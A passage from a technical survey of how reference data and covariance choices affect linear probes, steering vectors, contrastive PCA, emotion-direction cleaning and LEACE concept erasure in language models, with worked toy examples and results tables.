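The whitened cosine between the safety and reasoning directions goes from 0.47 at layer 0 to −0.23 at layer 30. The covariance comes from 300 harmful and 300 ordinary prompts pooled together, so it includes the difference between the two groups. This pulls the whitened cosine between that difference and any other direction towards zero. If the safety direction resembles the difference, a within-class covariance would have given a cosine with the reasoning direction further from zero, whether positive or negative.

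### A truth probe with and without its covariance

Marks and Tegmark motivate their covariance correction with a case in which truth lies along one direction and another feature, which varies independently of truth, lies at an angle to it. The difference in means recovers the truth direction because the other feature averages out, but scores along that direction still vary with the other feature. Multiplying the difference in means by $\Sigma^{-1}$ tilts it away from the other feature. The resulting probe detects truth better, although it no longer points along the truth direction. They also prove that logistic regression with unlimited data finds the same direction if the true and false groups are normally distributed with the same covariance.

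They apply the correction only when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements. A probe trained on statements like "The city of Baghdad is in China" uses $\Sigma^{-1}d$ on held-out statements about cities, but plain $d$ on statements about Spanish translations. This is sensible because the features that vary among statements about cities may differ from those that vary among statements about translations.

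They then tested the directions by adding or subtracting them while LLaMA-2 judged Spanish translations. An effect of 0 means no change, and an effect of 1 means that the model labelled false statements as true with the confidence it normally has for true ones (or the reverse).

| Training statements | Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
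|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

In the 13B model, the plain difference in means was far more effective, although both kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well. Step size may explain part of the gap. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that one step moved the probe's score from the average false statement to the average true one. That step is $d$ itself for the difference in means, but for any other direction it is the projection of $d$ onto that direction, which is shorter. In the example with variances (100, 1), the step would have length 1.41 for the difference in means and 1.01 for the whitened direction.

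The result still fits the algebra. Adding $d$ moves the average false activation exactly onto the average true one, but adding a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}d$ generally doesn't. So $\Sigma^{-1}d$ is a natural choice for a probe but a less obvious one for steering, and *Search for Truth from Reasoning* uses it for steering.

### The causal inner product

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) takes its covariance from the model's vocabulary instead of from text. Every token $y$ has an output vector $\gamma(y)$, called its unembedding. If $\lambda$ is the final activation for a context, the probability that $y$ comes next is proportional to $\exp(\lambda\cdot\gamma(y))$.

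These probabilities stay the same if we replace every $\gamma$ with $A\gamma$ and every $\lambda$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda$, for any invertible matrix $A$. Training depends on the vectors only through the probabilities, so it doesn't fix the angles between them. This is a bigger problem than the freedom to rotate the residual stream, because rotations preserve angles. Comparing directions therefore requires a further principle for choosing an inner product, the rule that turns two vectors into a similarity.

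Park and colleagues propose that causally separable concepts, meaning those that can vary freely of each other, should be perpendicular. English-to-French and male-to-female are an example. They assume that if someone picks a token at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French gives little information about its gender. From this they derive a family of inner products, and use the simplest:

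$$\langle a, b\rangle_C = a^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, b .$$

This inner product is the ordinary dot product after whitening the vocabulary. The derivation leaves one positive number per dimension undetermined, and the paper sets them all to 1 without a principle for that choice.

The reference distribution is unusual in giving "the" the same weight as a rare word fragment, though "the" is far more common in text. This is deliberate, because separable concepts can be correlated in natural text. If French text were disproportionately about men, for example, a covariance computed from natural text would mix language with gender.

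The same matrix gives their steering vector, $\bar\lambda = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma$, where $\bar\gamma$ averages differences such as "queen" minus "king". The formula has the same form as Fisher's, with the roles reversed. The difference between output vectors already works as a probe on final activations, and the inverse covariance converts it into a vector to add to them. For the same reason, the matching transformation for activations is $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{1/2}$, not its inverse. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) uses it to measure the length of differences between activations. At the last layer, this length is the standard deviation, over the vocabulary, of the logit changes the difference produces.

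Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B. For each word pair, they built the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked whether the held-out pair aligned with it. For 26 of the concepts, the held-out pairs aligned much better than random word pairs. When they added the male-to-female vector after "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five. In LLaMA-2, most separable concepts were nearly perpendicular under both the causal inner product and the ordinary dot product, but the causal inner product still did better. For example, the direction from common to rare words had a large ordinary dot product with many separable concepts, and a much smaller causal one. In Gemma-2B, the ordinary dot product did not reflect meaning at all, while the causal inner product still worked.

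The LessWrong post *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* argues that perpendicular concepts are weak evidence, because whitening makes almost everything nearly perpendicular. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all token vectors exactly perpendicular. Even with fewer dimensions, random vectors in $n$ dimensions have a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.02 for Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions. In that model, the whitened vectors for joy and sadness were nearly perpendicular instead of opposed. Vectors for categories of random objects were also nearly perpendicular, as were those for categories in an untrained output matrix.

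The objection applies to any study that treats a near-zero value as a sign of independence, as *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) does for pairs of language concepts. It might also explain some of the non-zero values. If all tokens were perpendicular and equally long, "accepts" minus "accept" and "accepting" minus "accept" would have a cosine of 0.5 because both subtract "accept". The held-out word pairs are better evidence because, with perpendicular tokens, a pair that shares no words with the others would have no alignment with their average.

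Later tests provide little evidence that this covariance has a special role. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) used it to carry concept directions from one language to another, in 17 models and four language pairs. The covariance's eigenvectors brought no measurable benefit in a randomised comparison that held the eigenvalues fixed. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) reached similar conclusions about Gemma 2B whether or not it applied whitening.

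The theory also covers only the two vector spaces at a model's output, but most safety probes read intermediate layers. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) defines its inner product on activations that depend on the input, partly to avoid relying on a fixed vocabulary.

### Too few activations

Estimating a covariance takes far more data than estimating a mean. A sample of $n$ activations has variance in at most $n-1$ directions. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, 600 activations would leave at least 3,497 directions with zero variance, and whitening would divide by zero. A common fix is a ridge, which adds a small constant to every eigenvalue. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* adds 0.001 to each eigenvalue of a covariance estimated from 600 activations. The inverse covariance then multiplies the zero-variance directions by 1,000, compared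 with about 3 for a direction with a variance of 0.3. The whitened cosine can therefore depend mostly on directions about which the sample contains no information.

Having more activations than coordinates does not fully solve the problem. Boudjemaa, Kalle and colleagues (2025), in *Whitening Spherical Gaussian Mixtures in the Large-Dimensional Regime*, analyse what happens when the number of dimensions $P$ and the number of samples $N$ are both large, with a fixed ratio $c = P/N$. If the true variance is $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the sample eigenvalues still spread over the range

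$$\sigma^2(1-\sqrt{c})^2 \quad\text{to}\quad \sigma^2(1+\sqrt{c})^2 .$$

When a covariance matrix is estimated from 8,192 activations with 4,096 coordinates each, its eigenvalues range from 0.09 to 2.91 even if every true eigenvalue is 1. Fisher's formula would then weight some directions 34 times as heavily as others because of sampling noise alone.

The eigenvectors are wrong too. Suppose one direction stands out from the noise with a true variance of $(1+\ell)\sigma^2$. If $\ell \le \sqrt{c}$, the sample eigenvector contains no trace of it. Above that threshold, the squared cosine between the true and estimated directions tends to

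$$\frac{\ell^2 - c}{\ell^2 + c\,\ell} .$$

For 500 dimensions and 5,000 samples, $c$ is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.32. A direction with 1.5 times the noise variance has $\ell = 0.5$. The squared cosine between the estimated and true directions is then 0.5, so the estimate is off by 45 degrees.

Boudjemaa and colleagues ran simulations of this size with two groups whose means should become perpendicular after whitening. At moderate noise levels, where only the stronger of the two eigenvectors was detectable, the whitened means fell on a single line. With less noise, they were still not perpendicular. A corrected whitening matrix, which adjusts each eigenvalue and compensates for the rotation, restores the right angle in the large-sample limit. But the correction assumes equal noise in all directions, which is far from true of language models.

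Most researchers use shrinkage instead, which blends the sample covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix:

$$\Sigma_\zeta = (1-\zeta)\,\Sigma + \zeta\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{P}\, I .$$

At $\zeta = 0$ this is full whitening, and at $\zeta = 1$ Fisher's discriminant becomes the plain difference in means. The Ledoit–Wolf estimator, which *Search for Truth from Reasoning* uses, chooses $\zeta$ from the data. Shrinkage also makes the direction less sensitive to the reference data, as the earlier example with $d = (1, 1)$ shows.

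| $\zeta$ | Direction from variances (100, 1) | Direction from variances (1, 100) | Cosine between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.01, 1) | (1, 0.01) | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | (0.06, 1) | (1, 0.06) | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | (0.34, 1) | (1, 0.34) | 0.61 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |

Shrinkage can fail on very small samples. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) pools all classes before applying Ledoit–Wolf, because the method fails when each class is estimated separately from two examples. Ledoit–Wolf estimates noise from how much the examples' individual contributions to the covariance differ. Two examples always lie at $r$ and $-r$ from their mean, so both contribute $rr^\top$. The estimated noise is therefore zero, and the method does not shrink the covariance.

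### What whitening did to measured bias

The word embedding association test uses cosine similarity to measure social bias, such as whether European-American names are closer than African-American names to pleasant words. It reports an effect size, and 0.8 or more counts as large. Anisotropy can distort this effect size in either direction. For example, the deviations (10, 1) and (−5, 3) have a dot product of −47. If the first coordinate has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, whitening turns them into (1, 1) and (−0.5, 3), which have a dot product of 2.5.

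Ono and colleagues ran ten such tests on seven models, before and after ZCA whitening. They fitted the transformation to WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using up to 100,000 sentences for the five models that compute a word's vector from its context and up to 100,000 vocabulary items for the two with fixed word vectors. With 768 coordinates and 100,000 sentences, sampling noise is small: estimated variances range from roughly 0.83 to 1.18 where the true value is 1.

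Of the 70 combinations of model and test, 12 lost significance, 10 gained it and 48 did not change. GPT-2, where random vectors had an average cosine of 0.997, changed the most. Its effect size for preferring musical instruments to weapons went from −0.87 to 1.05, and the one for linking mathematics with men and arts with women went from −0.58 to 0.69. But anisotropy did not reliably predict how much a model's results would change. RoBERTa had an average cosine of 0.954, yet it gained or lost significance on only one test.

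Whitening also raised the agreement between GPT-2's vectors and human ratings of word similarity, from 0.26 to 0.62 on one benchmark and from 0.10 to 0.41 on another. The gains were smaller in BERT and RoBERTa, and two models trained specifically to produce sentence vectors got slightly worse at comparing sentences. These figures combine the effects of subtracting the mean and rescaling, so they don't show how much the covariance contributed.

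The bias scores are harder to interpret. Ono and colleagues argue that the new associations of flowers and instruments with pleasantness are probably real, because psychologists find them reliably in people. But eight of the 12 lost effects were in the race tests, which also match well-established findings in people, so by the same argument whitening may have hidden real associations. Whitening shrinks any difference between the two groups of names along directions that vary a lot in Wikipedia text, whether or not that difference reflects bias.

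A different corpus could shrink other directions and change which effects disappear. Ono and colleagues did not vary the corpus or the ridge. They recommend reporting raw and whitened scores side by side.

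## Background data: removing variation the concept does not explain

Whitening rescales every direction according to how much the reference data vary along it. Researchers can instead remove just a few directions of unwanted variation. To find them, they need a background dataset, which is text that varies in topic, style and format much as the target examples do but doesn't contain the concept. They treat any variation in this text as unwanted.

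### Contrastive PCA

The idea comes from exploratory data analysis. *Exploring patterns enriched in a dataset with contrastive principal component analysis* (Abid, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with 5,000 images, each showing a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a photograph of grass. The leading components from ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) mostly describe the grass. Contrastive PCA uses a second set of images that show only grass to find directions in which the digit images vary a lot and the grass images vary little. Along these directions the 0s and 1s form separate clusters, although the method uses no labels.

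Let $C_X$ be the covariance of the target data and $C_Y$ that of the background. The variance along a unit vector $v$ is $v^\top C_X v$ in the first and $v^\top C_Y v$ in the second. Contrastive PCA maximises

$$v^\top C_X v - \alpha\, v^\top C_Y v = v^\top (C_X - \alpha C_Y)\, v ,$$

and the solutions are the eigenvectors of $C_X - \alpha C_Y$ with the largest eigenvalues. The weight $\alpha$ sets the price of background variance. At $\alpha = 0$ the method is ordinary PCA. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, only directions in which the background doesn't vary at all survive.

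Changing the background data changes the directions even if the target data stay the same. Suppose the target data have variances of 10, 4 and 3 on three uncorrelated coordinates, and $\alpha = 1$.

| Background variances | Target minus background | Top direction |
|---|---|---|
| No background | 10, 4, 3 | First coordinate |
| 10, 1, 3 | 0, 3, 0 | Second coordinate |
| 10, 4, 1 | 0, 0, 2 | Third coordinate |

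The weight $\alpha$ also affects which coordinate ranks first. With the background in the second row, the first coordinate does until $\alpha$ exceeds 2/3. Abid and colleagues run the method with 40 values of $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 1,000, and show the user a few that give clearly different results. Fermino de Oliveira, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets with generalized contrastive PCA*, attribute the method's limited adoption to this tuning. Jackson, Carilli and Pachter (2026), in *The Rayleigh Quotient and Contrastive Principal Component Analysis II*, instead use a ratio that needs no weight, which in its simplest form is $v^\top C_X v \,/\, v^\top C_Y v$. Maximising it amounts to whitening with the background covariance and then running PCA, so directions with tiny variances can rank first. A coordinate with a target variance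 of 0.01 and a background variance of 0.001 would rank above all three coordinates in the table.

Abid and colleagues say that the background data have a large influence on the result and should lack the pattern of interest. But they needn't match the unwanted variation exactly. In the digit experiment, photographs of the sky worked about as well as photographs of grass, because neighbouring pixels vary together in similar ways in both.

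Contrastive PCA has two limitations for steering. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so it doesn't indicate which direction increases the concept. Also, if every target example shows the concept equally strongly, the concept adds no variance to the target data and the method doesn't detect it.

### Contrastive Covariance Steering

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues avoid both problems by using the background to filter a difference in means. Their method, Contrastive Covariance Steering, needs examples of several concepts, or classes. One class $t$ is the target, and all the others together serve as the background.

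The first step computes each class's mean $\mu_c$, averages these means into a grand mean $\mu_G$, and takes the displacement $\delta_c = \mu_c - \mu_G$ of every class. The second step measures how far each class scatters around the grand mean, instead of around its own:

$$S_c = \Sigma_c + \delta_c \delta_c^\top ,$$

where $\Sigma_c$ is the covariance within the class. Because the scatter includes the displacement, a concept that all the target examples share now counts. The third step subtracts the average scatter of the $n$ other classes, with a weight $r$ that plays the part of $\alpha$:

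$$A_t = S_t - \frac{r}{n} \sum_{c \neq t} S_c .$$

Finally, the $k$ eigenvectors of $A_t$ with the largest eigenvalues become the columns of a matrix $W$, and the steering vector is the part of the target's displacement that lies in their span:

$$v_t = W W^\top \delta_t .$$

The displacement determines the sign of $v_t$. Xenos and colleagues scale $v_t$ to length 1 and add it to every token's activation in proportion to that activation's length.

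A two-coordinate example shows what the filter does. The first coordinate represents topic and the second represents the concept. The target examples have a variance of 1 on each coordinate, but most of them happen to share a topic, so $\delta_t$ = (3, 1). The table gives the direction for $k = 1$, assuming that topic and concept are uncorrelated in the other classes.

| Average scatter of the other classes (topic, concept) | Weight $r$ | Direction | Cosine with the concept |
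|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 | (1, 0.33) | 0.32 |
| (12, 1) | 1 | (1, 1.62) | 0.85 |
| (12, 1) | 5 | (1, 15.7) | 1.00 |
| (0, 1) | 5 | (1, 0.22) | 0.21 |
| (1, 12) | 5 | (1, 0.05) | 0.05 |

The filter returns the original displacement when the background has no weight. If the other classes cover many topics, a larger weight removes almost all of the topic. If they don't vary in topic, the filter treats the topic as part of the concept and does worse than no filter. If they vary mainly along the concept itself, the filter removes the concept and keeps the topic.

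### A planted topic

Xenos and colleagues tested the filter by deliberately introducing a confounder. They used ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark with narrow concepts such as references to islands or phrases about dog training. They grouped the dataset's instructions into five topics by clustering their activations, then built two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from a single topic. A language model graded each steered response from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. The score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is low if any grade is low.

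| Steering vector | Score, natural mix | Score, 90% one topic | Cosine with the planted topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement from the grand mean | 0.565 | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| The same, after projection | About 0.62 | 0.543 | 0.071 |
| The same, with the topic removed using its labels | | 0.583 | 0 |

Without projection, the skew made the steering vector close to a topic vector and lowered its score by 46%. Projection reduced the loss to 12%. The last row is a best case because it requires knowing the confounder in advance. Projection closed about 86% of the gap to that best case without any topic labels.

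However, the test favors the method, because topics found by clustering activations are large sources of variation more or less by construction, as in the third row of the previous table. A quirk that only the target examples have, such as a formatting habit of whoever wrote them, would be closer to the fourth row, and the experiment doesn't include such a case.

### Gains, and how much of them comes from the background

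The main comparison tests the method against six other steering methods on three models and four benchmarks. The method scored highest in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B. The truthfulness score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative answers, and the last two columns are ratings from 0 to 100.

| Method | Truthfulness | AxBench concepts (0–2) | Personality traits | Emotions |
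|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Asking in the prompt | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Difference in means | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Best of the six other steering methods | 85.7 | 0.53 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Contrastive Covariance Steering, $k$ = 32, $r$ = 1 | 89.3 | 0.70 | 76.5 | 88.7 |
| Contrastive Covariance Steering, tuned | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

Prompting for the concept still worked best on AxBench in all three models, but Contrastive Covariance Steering did better in long conversations. Over 20 turns with Qwen3-8B, the share of replies that were both fluent and on-concept fell from 93% to 80% with Contrastive Covariance Steering, from 91% to 71% with a system prompt, and from 36% to 10% with the difference in means. Ratings from 23 people put five of the methods in the same order as the language model that did the grading.

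The tuned scores are probably a little too high, because Xenos and colleagues picked the steering strength by its score on the evaluation prompts, although they chose $k$ and $r$ for each concept by cross-validation. They did the same for the other methods, which have fewer settings to choose. With one fixed setting for everything, the method still beat all six in 10 of the 12 combinations.

In two ablations on AxBench, adding the projection raised the score by 0.28 to 0.36 points for a plain difference in means and by 0.17 to 0.19 points for the displacement from the grand mean. So the benefits of the grand mean and the projection partly overlap, though combining them gave the best score in every model.

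The other ablation changes the reference data directly. For 20 target concepts, Xenos and colleagues drew between 0 and 50 background concepts at random from a separate pool of 470. Adding five or ten gave most of the improvement over a single concept-free class. The score peaked at 0.814 with 20 background concepts and dropped with 50. A larger sample is more likely to include concepts closely related to the target, and the method then treats what they share with the target as nuisance variation.

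The tuned weights are a reason for caution about the role of the background. The weight was $r = 0$ for five of the 21 combinations of model and emotion, including anger, contempt and sadness in Llama-3.1-8B. At that setting the other emotions still contribute to the grand mean, but their scatter has no effect, and the projection keeps only the strongest directions of the target class. Some of the benefit must therefore come from discarding weak, noisy directions, which requires no background.

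### Removing the components of neutral text

Researchers often don't have a pool of related concepts. Sofroniew and colleagues used neutral text as the background for their emotion vectors instead. They collected activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, took as many leading principal components as were needed to explain 50% of the variance, and subtracted each emotion vector's projection onto them. If the components are the columns of $U$, the cleaned vector is

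$$\tilde v = (I - UU^\top)\, v .$$

This applies an infinite penalty to a few background directions and none to the others.

Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues examined the effect most closely in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* They built directions for eight emotions in two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, using 7,417 labelled texts. They then fitted components to 12,810 neutral texts from the same dataset. At the layers they chose, the first component explained 99.74% of the neutral variance in the smaller model and 99.12% in the larger, so the 50% rule removed only one direction, as would any threshold from 30% to 70%.

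A component that large probably has little to do with neutrality. Khan and colleagues' averages include the first token of each text, so the component may mostly reflect massive activations and text length.

Removing this variation greatly improved detection. Averaged over all layers and all eight emotions, the AUROC for telling one emotion from the rest rose from 0.616 to 0.883 in the smaller model and from 0.611 to 0.891 in the larger.

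In a toy calculation that comes close to these figures, texts have a variance of 100 on the first coordinate and 1 on the second, so the first holds 99% of the variance. Texts with the emotion differ from the rest by (3, 1.7) on average. If scores are normally distributed, those along (3, 1.7) have an AUROC of only 0.61, because the variation on the first coordinate is large compared with the difference between the groups. Deleting that coordinate discards some real difference between the groups but removes far more noise, so scores along the remaining direction, (0, 1.7), have an AUROC of 0.89.

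### Why fitted probes did not improve

Khan and colleagues also trained logistic regressions to predict whether a text was positive or negative from its eight emotion scores. They used tweets and sentences from film reviews. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Input to the probe | 0.5B, reviews | 0.5B, tweets | 3B, reviews | 3B, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on the raw directions | 81.9 | 88.7 | 79.1 | 90.7 |
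| Scores on the cleaned directions | 81.8 | 88.0 | 78.2 | 90.1 |
| The whole activation | 89.1 | 91.7 | 91.3 | 93.5 |

Cleaning made the probes very slightly worse in all four cases. This is consistent with the large gain in AUROC, because fitting a probe can already cancel the noise that cleaning removes. Suppose a second emotion in the toy example has the direction (3, −1.7). Subtracting its score from the first emotion's score cancels the noisy coordinate and leaves only the useful one. Logistic regression can find that combination by itself, so removing the component beforehand adds nothing and discards what little information it held. A single direction used as it stands is not combined with others in this way, so cleaning can still improve it.

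Khan and colleagues' geometric measurements support this explanation. They computed a sentiment direction, the mean of positive texts minus the mean of negative ones, and measured the share of its squared length that lies in the space spanned by the eight emotion directions. For tweets, cleaning raised this share from 59% to 67% in the smaller model and from 57% to 63% in the larger. For reviews, the share hardly changed. Cleaning had a much larger effect on a single valence direction, the average of the four positive emotions minus that of the four negative ones. Its cosine with the sentiment direction for tweets rose from 0.08 to 0.72 in one model and from 0.17 to 0.66 in the other.

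Steering also uses a single direction, so cleaning should help it, and it did. Khan and colleagues added or subtracted a step equal to 5% of each activation's length and measured, in log-probability, how much this shifted the model's preference for the answer "positive" over "negative". They compared the emotion directions with 50 random ones.

| Model and texts | Raw valence | Cleaned valence | Sentiment direction | Strongest of 50 random directions |
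|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, reviews | 0.101 | 0.799 | 1.185 | 0.219 |
| 3B, reviews | 0.342 | 1.208 | 2.326 | 0.473 |
| 0.5B, tweets | 0.112 | 0.393 | 0.398 | 0.187 |
| 3B, tweets | 0.276 | 1.214 | 1.305 | 0.590 |

The raw direction never beat the strongest random one. Anyone who had tested only that version would have concluded that emotion directions have no special influence on sentiment. All the steps had the same length, and most of the raw direction's step probably went along the neutral component, which has little effect on the answer. Removing that component left more of the step to change sentiment.

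### Energy-matched random controls

Khan and colleagues also removed the eight emotion directions from the activations while each model judged sentiment. The directions span seven dimensions because the unscaled contrasts sum to zero. Removing all seven lowered accuracy on tweets by 9.3 points in the smaller model and 9.7 in the larger, compared with 0.8 and 0.5 for seven random dimensions.

The comparison is uneven because activations are much larger along some directions than others. Khan and colleagues measured each change by its energy, the squared length of the change divided by that of the activation. In the smaller model, which has 896 coordinates, seven random dimensions hold about 7/896 of the energy, or 0.8%. Removing the raw emotion directions changed 4.7% of it. In the larger model, the figures were 0.35% and 8.1%. A change that much larger might do more damage regardless of its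 direction.

To control for this, they removed only a fraction $\beta$ of the emotion component,

$$h \to h - \beta\, QQ^\top h ,$$

where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the emotion space. For each text they adjusted $\beta$ until the energy equalled that of a random removal. Since energy grows with $\beta^2$, the typical $\beta$ for the raw directions must have been about 0.4 in the smaller model and 0.2 in the larger. The table shows how many more points of accuracy the emotion removal cost than the random one, averaged over 50 random spaces.

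| Directions removed | 0.5B, tweets | 3B, tweets | 0.5B, reviews | 3B, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 2.39 | 1.10 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Cleaned | 2.23 | 1.19 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

The apparent advantage over random directions on tweets thus shrank from about nine points to one or two. After correction for eight comparisons, the effects remained significant on tweets but not on reviews. For the larger model, the more conservative confidence intervals include zero even on tweets. Cleaning made little difference on tweets, presumably because removing a whole space removes the sentiment part whether or not it also removes a noisy component.

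Even matched random directions are a weak control, because they can point anywhere in the space, while text activations vary along relatively few directions that the model is likely to use. A harder test would remove the seven leading components of neutral text, scaled to the same energy. The emotion space also contains 41% to 67% of the sentiment direction, so the damage may come from removing sentiment rather than anything specific to emotions.

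### Other neutral sets

Neutral backgrounds vary widely in size. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) uses 96 neutral passages and estimates a fixed ten components instead of applying a variance threshold. In Khan and colleagues' models, using a fixed ten would have removed nine further components that together hold under 1% of the neutral variance.

Hollowell had to reconstruct the neutral set for the replication on Gemma 2 27B, because Sofroniew and colleagues published their prompt for neutral dialogues but not the dialogues. Cleaning with 500 new dialogues removed 18% of the emotion vectors' variance. At layer 31, the correlation between the vectors' first principal component and human ratings of pleasantness rose from 0.68 to 0.72. The correlation between the second component and ratings of arousal, meaning how agitated or calm an emotion is, rose from 0.62 to 0.67. These gains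 are modest next to Khan and colleagues' jump in AUROC. The two studies used different measures, but Hollowell also averaged activations from the 50th token onwards, which probably left no massive first-token component for the cleaning to remove.

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, applied the 50% rule to only 40 neutral stories. They studied two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and had each model write a full set of stories. With Gemma's stories, the correlation of the second component with arousal peaked at 0.45 in one model and 0.41 in the other. With those written by Apertus it never exceeded 0.21. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories contain more cues to arousal. But each model also wrote the neutral stories for its own set, so the background changed together with the target examples, and the experiment can't tell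 which of them mattered.

*Reading Between The Lines* (Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) applies neutral-text removal in a project that aims to simulate difficult witnesses so that lawyers can practise questioning them. To compare simulated with real testimony, the researchers built directions for 23 emotions in Llama-3.1-8B from 125 stories per emotion, then removed the components that explained 50% of the variance in 250 neutral stories. On held-out stories, the correct emotion had an average rank of 3.9 out of 23, compared with 12 expected by chance. They report no ranking for the directions before this removal, so its effect on the result is unknown.

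The bigger problem is that the background resembles the training stories, not the testimony. Removing the variation among neutral stories does not remove features peculiar to legal transcripts, such as clipped answers and procedural language. When Vetticaden and colleagues tracked emotion scores through each deposition, the first principal component largely separated real from simulated witnesses. In one example, the real witness's scores ran from about 0.05 to 0.30 and the simulated witness's from 0 to 0.08. They interpret this to mean that simulated witnesses have a narrower emotional range, which may be right, but a difference in transcript style could produce the same pattern. Neutral passages from real depositions would have been a better background.

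### When the background contains the concept

All these methods assume that the background data don't vary along the concept. Centring requires only that neutral texts be neutral on average. A collection that is half mildly cheerful and half mildly gloomy meets this weaker condition, but cheerfulness could easily be among its leading components, and projecting those out would remove it from every emotion vector.

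The loss depends on how closely a removed component lines up with the concept. If their cosine similarity is $\rho$, the part of the concept's direction that survives has a cosine of

$$\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$$

with the original. An overlap of 0.5 leaves 0.87, an overlap of 0.9 leaves 0.44, and a perfect overlap leaves nothing but estimation noise. Components unrelated to the concept do almost no harm. Ten random directions in Gemma 2 27B's 4,608 dimensions would hold about 0.2% of a vector's squared length.

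One result in Hollowell's replication looks like such a loss. When Hollowell built emotion vectors from the model's input embeddings, before any layer had run, cleaning raised the correlation with pleasantness from 0.38 to 0.48 but lowered the correlation with arousal from 0.28 to 0.18. Perhaps the neutral dialogues use livelier words on some topics than on others. The evidence is weak, because the ratings cover only 45 emotions and cleaning might instead have moved arousal from the second principal component to another.

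The condition may be harder to meet for a safety concept. Ordinary chat includes flattery, role-play and confident guesses, so it may not meet the condition for a dishonesty direction, even though it seems a natural background. A researcher could score labelled honest and dishonest answers along each component before removing it. A component that separates them might reflect a confounder such as length, so the check needs pairs of answers that differ only in honesty.

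Khan and colleagues' setup was accidentally well protected against contamination. One component held over 99% of the neutral variance, so the remaining variance would have to grow more than a hundredfold before the 50% rule removed a second component. The neutral set could have contained a good deal of emotional text without changing which component the rule removed. If researchers filter out massive activations first, as they generally should, the same rule also removes some of the ordinary variation in the text, so it matters whether the neutral examples are really neutral.

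## Concept erasure: what is removed and what replaces it

Researchers can also use projection to remove the target concept itself from a model's activations while the model runs, to stop it from using the concept or to find out how much the model relied on it. The reference data then determine what the edit removes and what value it leaves in its place.

### Linear guardedness

Let $z$ be 1 for texts that show the concept and 0 for the rest. Activations linearly guard the concept if no linear predictor of $z$ does better than the best constant guess, whatever convex loss function measures its errors. *LEACE* proves that this holds exactly when the two groups of texts have the same mean activation.

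One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. Replacing every activation with its class's mean never raises a linear predictor's expected loss. If the two means are equal, the predictor then gives the same output for every text, so it can't have beaten a constant guess in the first place. For the other half, start from the best constant guess under logistic regression and let the weights $w$ move away from zero. The gradient of the expected loss there is $-\mathrm{Cov}(x,z)$, so if the covariance isn't zero, a small step improves the prediction. And since

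$$\mathrm{Cov}(x,z) = p(1-p)\,d ,$$

where $p$ is the share of texts with the concept and $d$ the difference in means, zero covariance and equal means are the same condition.

### Whiten, project, unwhiten

Suppose the edit is $r(x) = Px + b$, where $P$ is a matrix and $b$ is a constant vector. The covariance between the edited activations and the label is then $p(1-p)\,Pd$, so the edit erases the concept if and only if $Pd = 0$. Of the many edits that meet this condition, LEACE changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance between old and new.

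Let $m$ be the mean of the activations and $S$ their covariance. LEACE first whitens, which turns $x$ into $u = S^{-1/2}(x-m)$ and the difference in means into $S^{-1/2}d$. It then projects out the component of $u$ along that difference. Finally it multiplies by $S^{1/2}$ and adds $m$ back, which returns the result to the original coordinates. For a concept with two classes, the three steps combine into

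$$r(x) = x - d\,\frac{d^\top S^{-1}(x-m)}{d^\top S^{-1} d} .$$

The formula moves each activation along the difference in means $d$, by an amount computed with Fisher's discriminant, $S^{-1}d$. Including the difference between the classes in $S$ doesn't change the result, because it only rescales $S^{-1}d$ and the scale cancels.

The eight toy answers, with $d$ = (2, 1) and an overall mean of (11, 2.5), show how much the edits can differ.

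| Edit | (14, 2) becomes | Both class means become | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain projection | (2, −4) | (1.2, −2.4) | 124.7 |
| Projection after subtracting $m$, then adding it back | (11.8, 0.9) | (11, 2.5) | 4.65 |
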